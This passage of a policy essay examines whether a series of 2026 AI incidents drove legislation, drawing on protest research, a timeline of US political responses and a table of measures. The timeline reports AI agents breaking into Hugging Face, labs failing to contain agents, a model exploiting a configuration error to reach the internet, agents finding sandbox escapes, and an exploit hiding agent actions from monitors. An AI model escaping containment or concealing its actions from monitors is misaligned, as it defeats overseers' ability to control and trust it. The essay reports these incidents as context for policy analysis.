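Four cases can't establish that any of these conditions is necessary, and the comet shows that having someone to blame isn't. Nobody was responsible for the comet, but astronomers didn't need a culprit because no industry stood to lose from telescopes. A responsible party probably matters more when a law will cost a company money, because campaigners then have to explain why that company should pay.

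### Does disruptive protest help?

Protest movements can supply the organised pressure, but reformers disagree about whether disruption helps. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg and colleagues reported experiments in which people who learned of extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, became less supportive of the movement behind them. But most movements contain several groups, and a radical one may make the others look reasonable. Brent Simpson and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 2,772 participants, who read about climate or animal rights campaigners. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, but not when it only made radical demands.

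Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil's activists disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is a correlation, and greater sympathy for a charity may not lead to a vote in Parliament.

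Violence seems riskier. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones tended to increase white support for the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 election. On this evidence, blocking the door of an AI laboratory may help more moderate campaign groups, but injuring an engineer would probably harm them all.

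### July to December 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

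By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced failures to contain AI agents. At an event in Washington on 24 August, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports from companies were insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic may have had more influence on Congress. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill largely because of the resignation.

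President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed new rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the issue a "hoax" and that Johnson thought companies could "self-police". Several safety bills had sponsors from both parties, but none had enough support to pass.

On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate to ask for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The groups ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. Congressman Greg Casar sent his letter to Anthropic the same month.

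OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found several ways to do so. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying this was "11 days" after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new approach that includes offline environments.

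The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors, but they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs.

The White House responded on 29 September with the voluntary accord and an executive order. The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). That day the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). In November he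 said the financial regulator would soon make companies use the new term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) links the renaming to the technology's poor public image.

The politics changed on 3 November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new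 Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the election result.

New proposals followed, including a bill of 10 November that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The bill goes further than the voluntary scheme Trump ordered in June (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* compares the two). Members of both parties launched an AI safety caucus that plans to assess serious incidents and advise Congress on them. Several incoming committee leaders promised to investigate technology companies. On 3 December the accord's signatories met officials again, and the White House said the signatories "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by the end of January, CNA reports.

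### What the incidents caused

Much of this activity had begun before July.

| Measure | Before the incidents | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York** | Already passed | No new law needed for their duties to begin |
| **Government testing of models before release** | Voluntary scheme ordered on 2 June | Bill to make it compulsory |
| **FRONTIER Act, on companies' safety frameworks** | Draft published in June | Sponsor reworks it to expand incident reporting |
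| **Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar** | Similar bill left committee in the last Congress | New negotiations |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Perhaps in draft | Introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| **White House accord** | Voluntary commitments since 2023 | New promises of outside audits |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | No pause | Direct response to an incident |

The pause is the only item in the table with an undisputed cause. The timing of the accord also suggests that the incidents prompted it, although executives were issuing warnings by then and the White House may have been responding to those. The Kill Switch Act has detailed cost thresholds and penalties, which two legislators are unlikely to have worked out in two days. They probably already had the idea, and the breach gave them a reason to introduce the bill. The elections would have taken place anyway, and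 nobody can say how many seats would have gone differently without the incidents.

Someone applying Birkland and Kingdon in late July would have expected plenty of attention and no federal law. Most of the conditions for policy change were in place. OpenAI had admitted responsibility, legislators had drafts, and advocacy groups were ready. The cause was less clear, and *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that some people dismissed the breach as a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. No one had died and there was little to film, so the case was closer to Three Mile Island than to *Exxon Valdez*. Above all, the politics were unfavorable. The June order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, so the president's position was public before the breach.

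By early December, Congress hadn't enacted any of the safety bills in the table. A second scandal during the same Congress is a better test of the theory. In November, questions about Nvidia's chip sales to China and its chief executive's conduct led members of both parties to demand tighter export controls. They had several bills ready and a defence bill to attach them to. Johnson, who opposed slowing AI down, joined the Democratic leader in supporting chip restrictions. If the theory is right, those restrictions should become law before any general safety rules.

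The theory fit other events less well. A researcher's resignation seems to have moved the Senate more than the breach did. Kingdon's account is about governments, so it gave no reason to expect a company to act first. The climate practitioner expected the news to move on and the window to close, but candidates were still talking about AI in November. Further incidents probably helped, since DeLeo and colleagues report that windows tend to open after experience accumulates, and seldom after a single event. Opposition to data centres also gave AI the closest thing it has to a mass movement, though many of its supporters want lower bills rather than safer models. William Lawrence, a new member of Congress from Michigan, ran against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

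A safety bill would still be hard to pass in the next Congress. It needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats need four Republicans. To override a veto, they need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin suggests starting with measures both parties like, and adding safety measures to bills that Congress has to pass. The right-to-know rules of 1986 became law that way.

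### Laws made in a hurry

After an accident, frightened legislators can pass bad laws. In 1991, after dogs had mauled several people, the British Parliament rushed through a ban on four types of dog, including the pit bull terrier. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England later rose. The rise may have several causes, but banning a few types could not prevent attacks by other dogs.

Even a sensible-looking law doesn't prove that anyone has understood the accident. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes. Birkland has criticised his own early theory as "rather mechanistic" for suggesting that events teach governments about the real problem.

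The AI bills already show signs of this. The Kill Switch Act was inspired by the Hugging Face breach but might not have applied to it. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill of 10 November requires a review before release or deployment, so it would probably have missed that model too. A duty to report serious incidents would have applied to the breach if it covered models still under test.

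LawAI's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose "radical optionality" as a way to avoid both haste and delay. Governments would hold back from heavy regulation for now, but quickly build the expertise, sources of information and legal powers to act later. This would leave fewer decisions to make in the weeks after an accident. But legislators would have to grant those powers while voters were calm, and the history of asteroid detection suggests they would be slow to fund such preparations.
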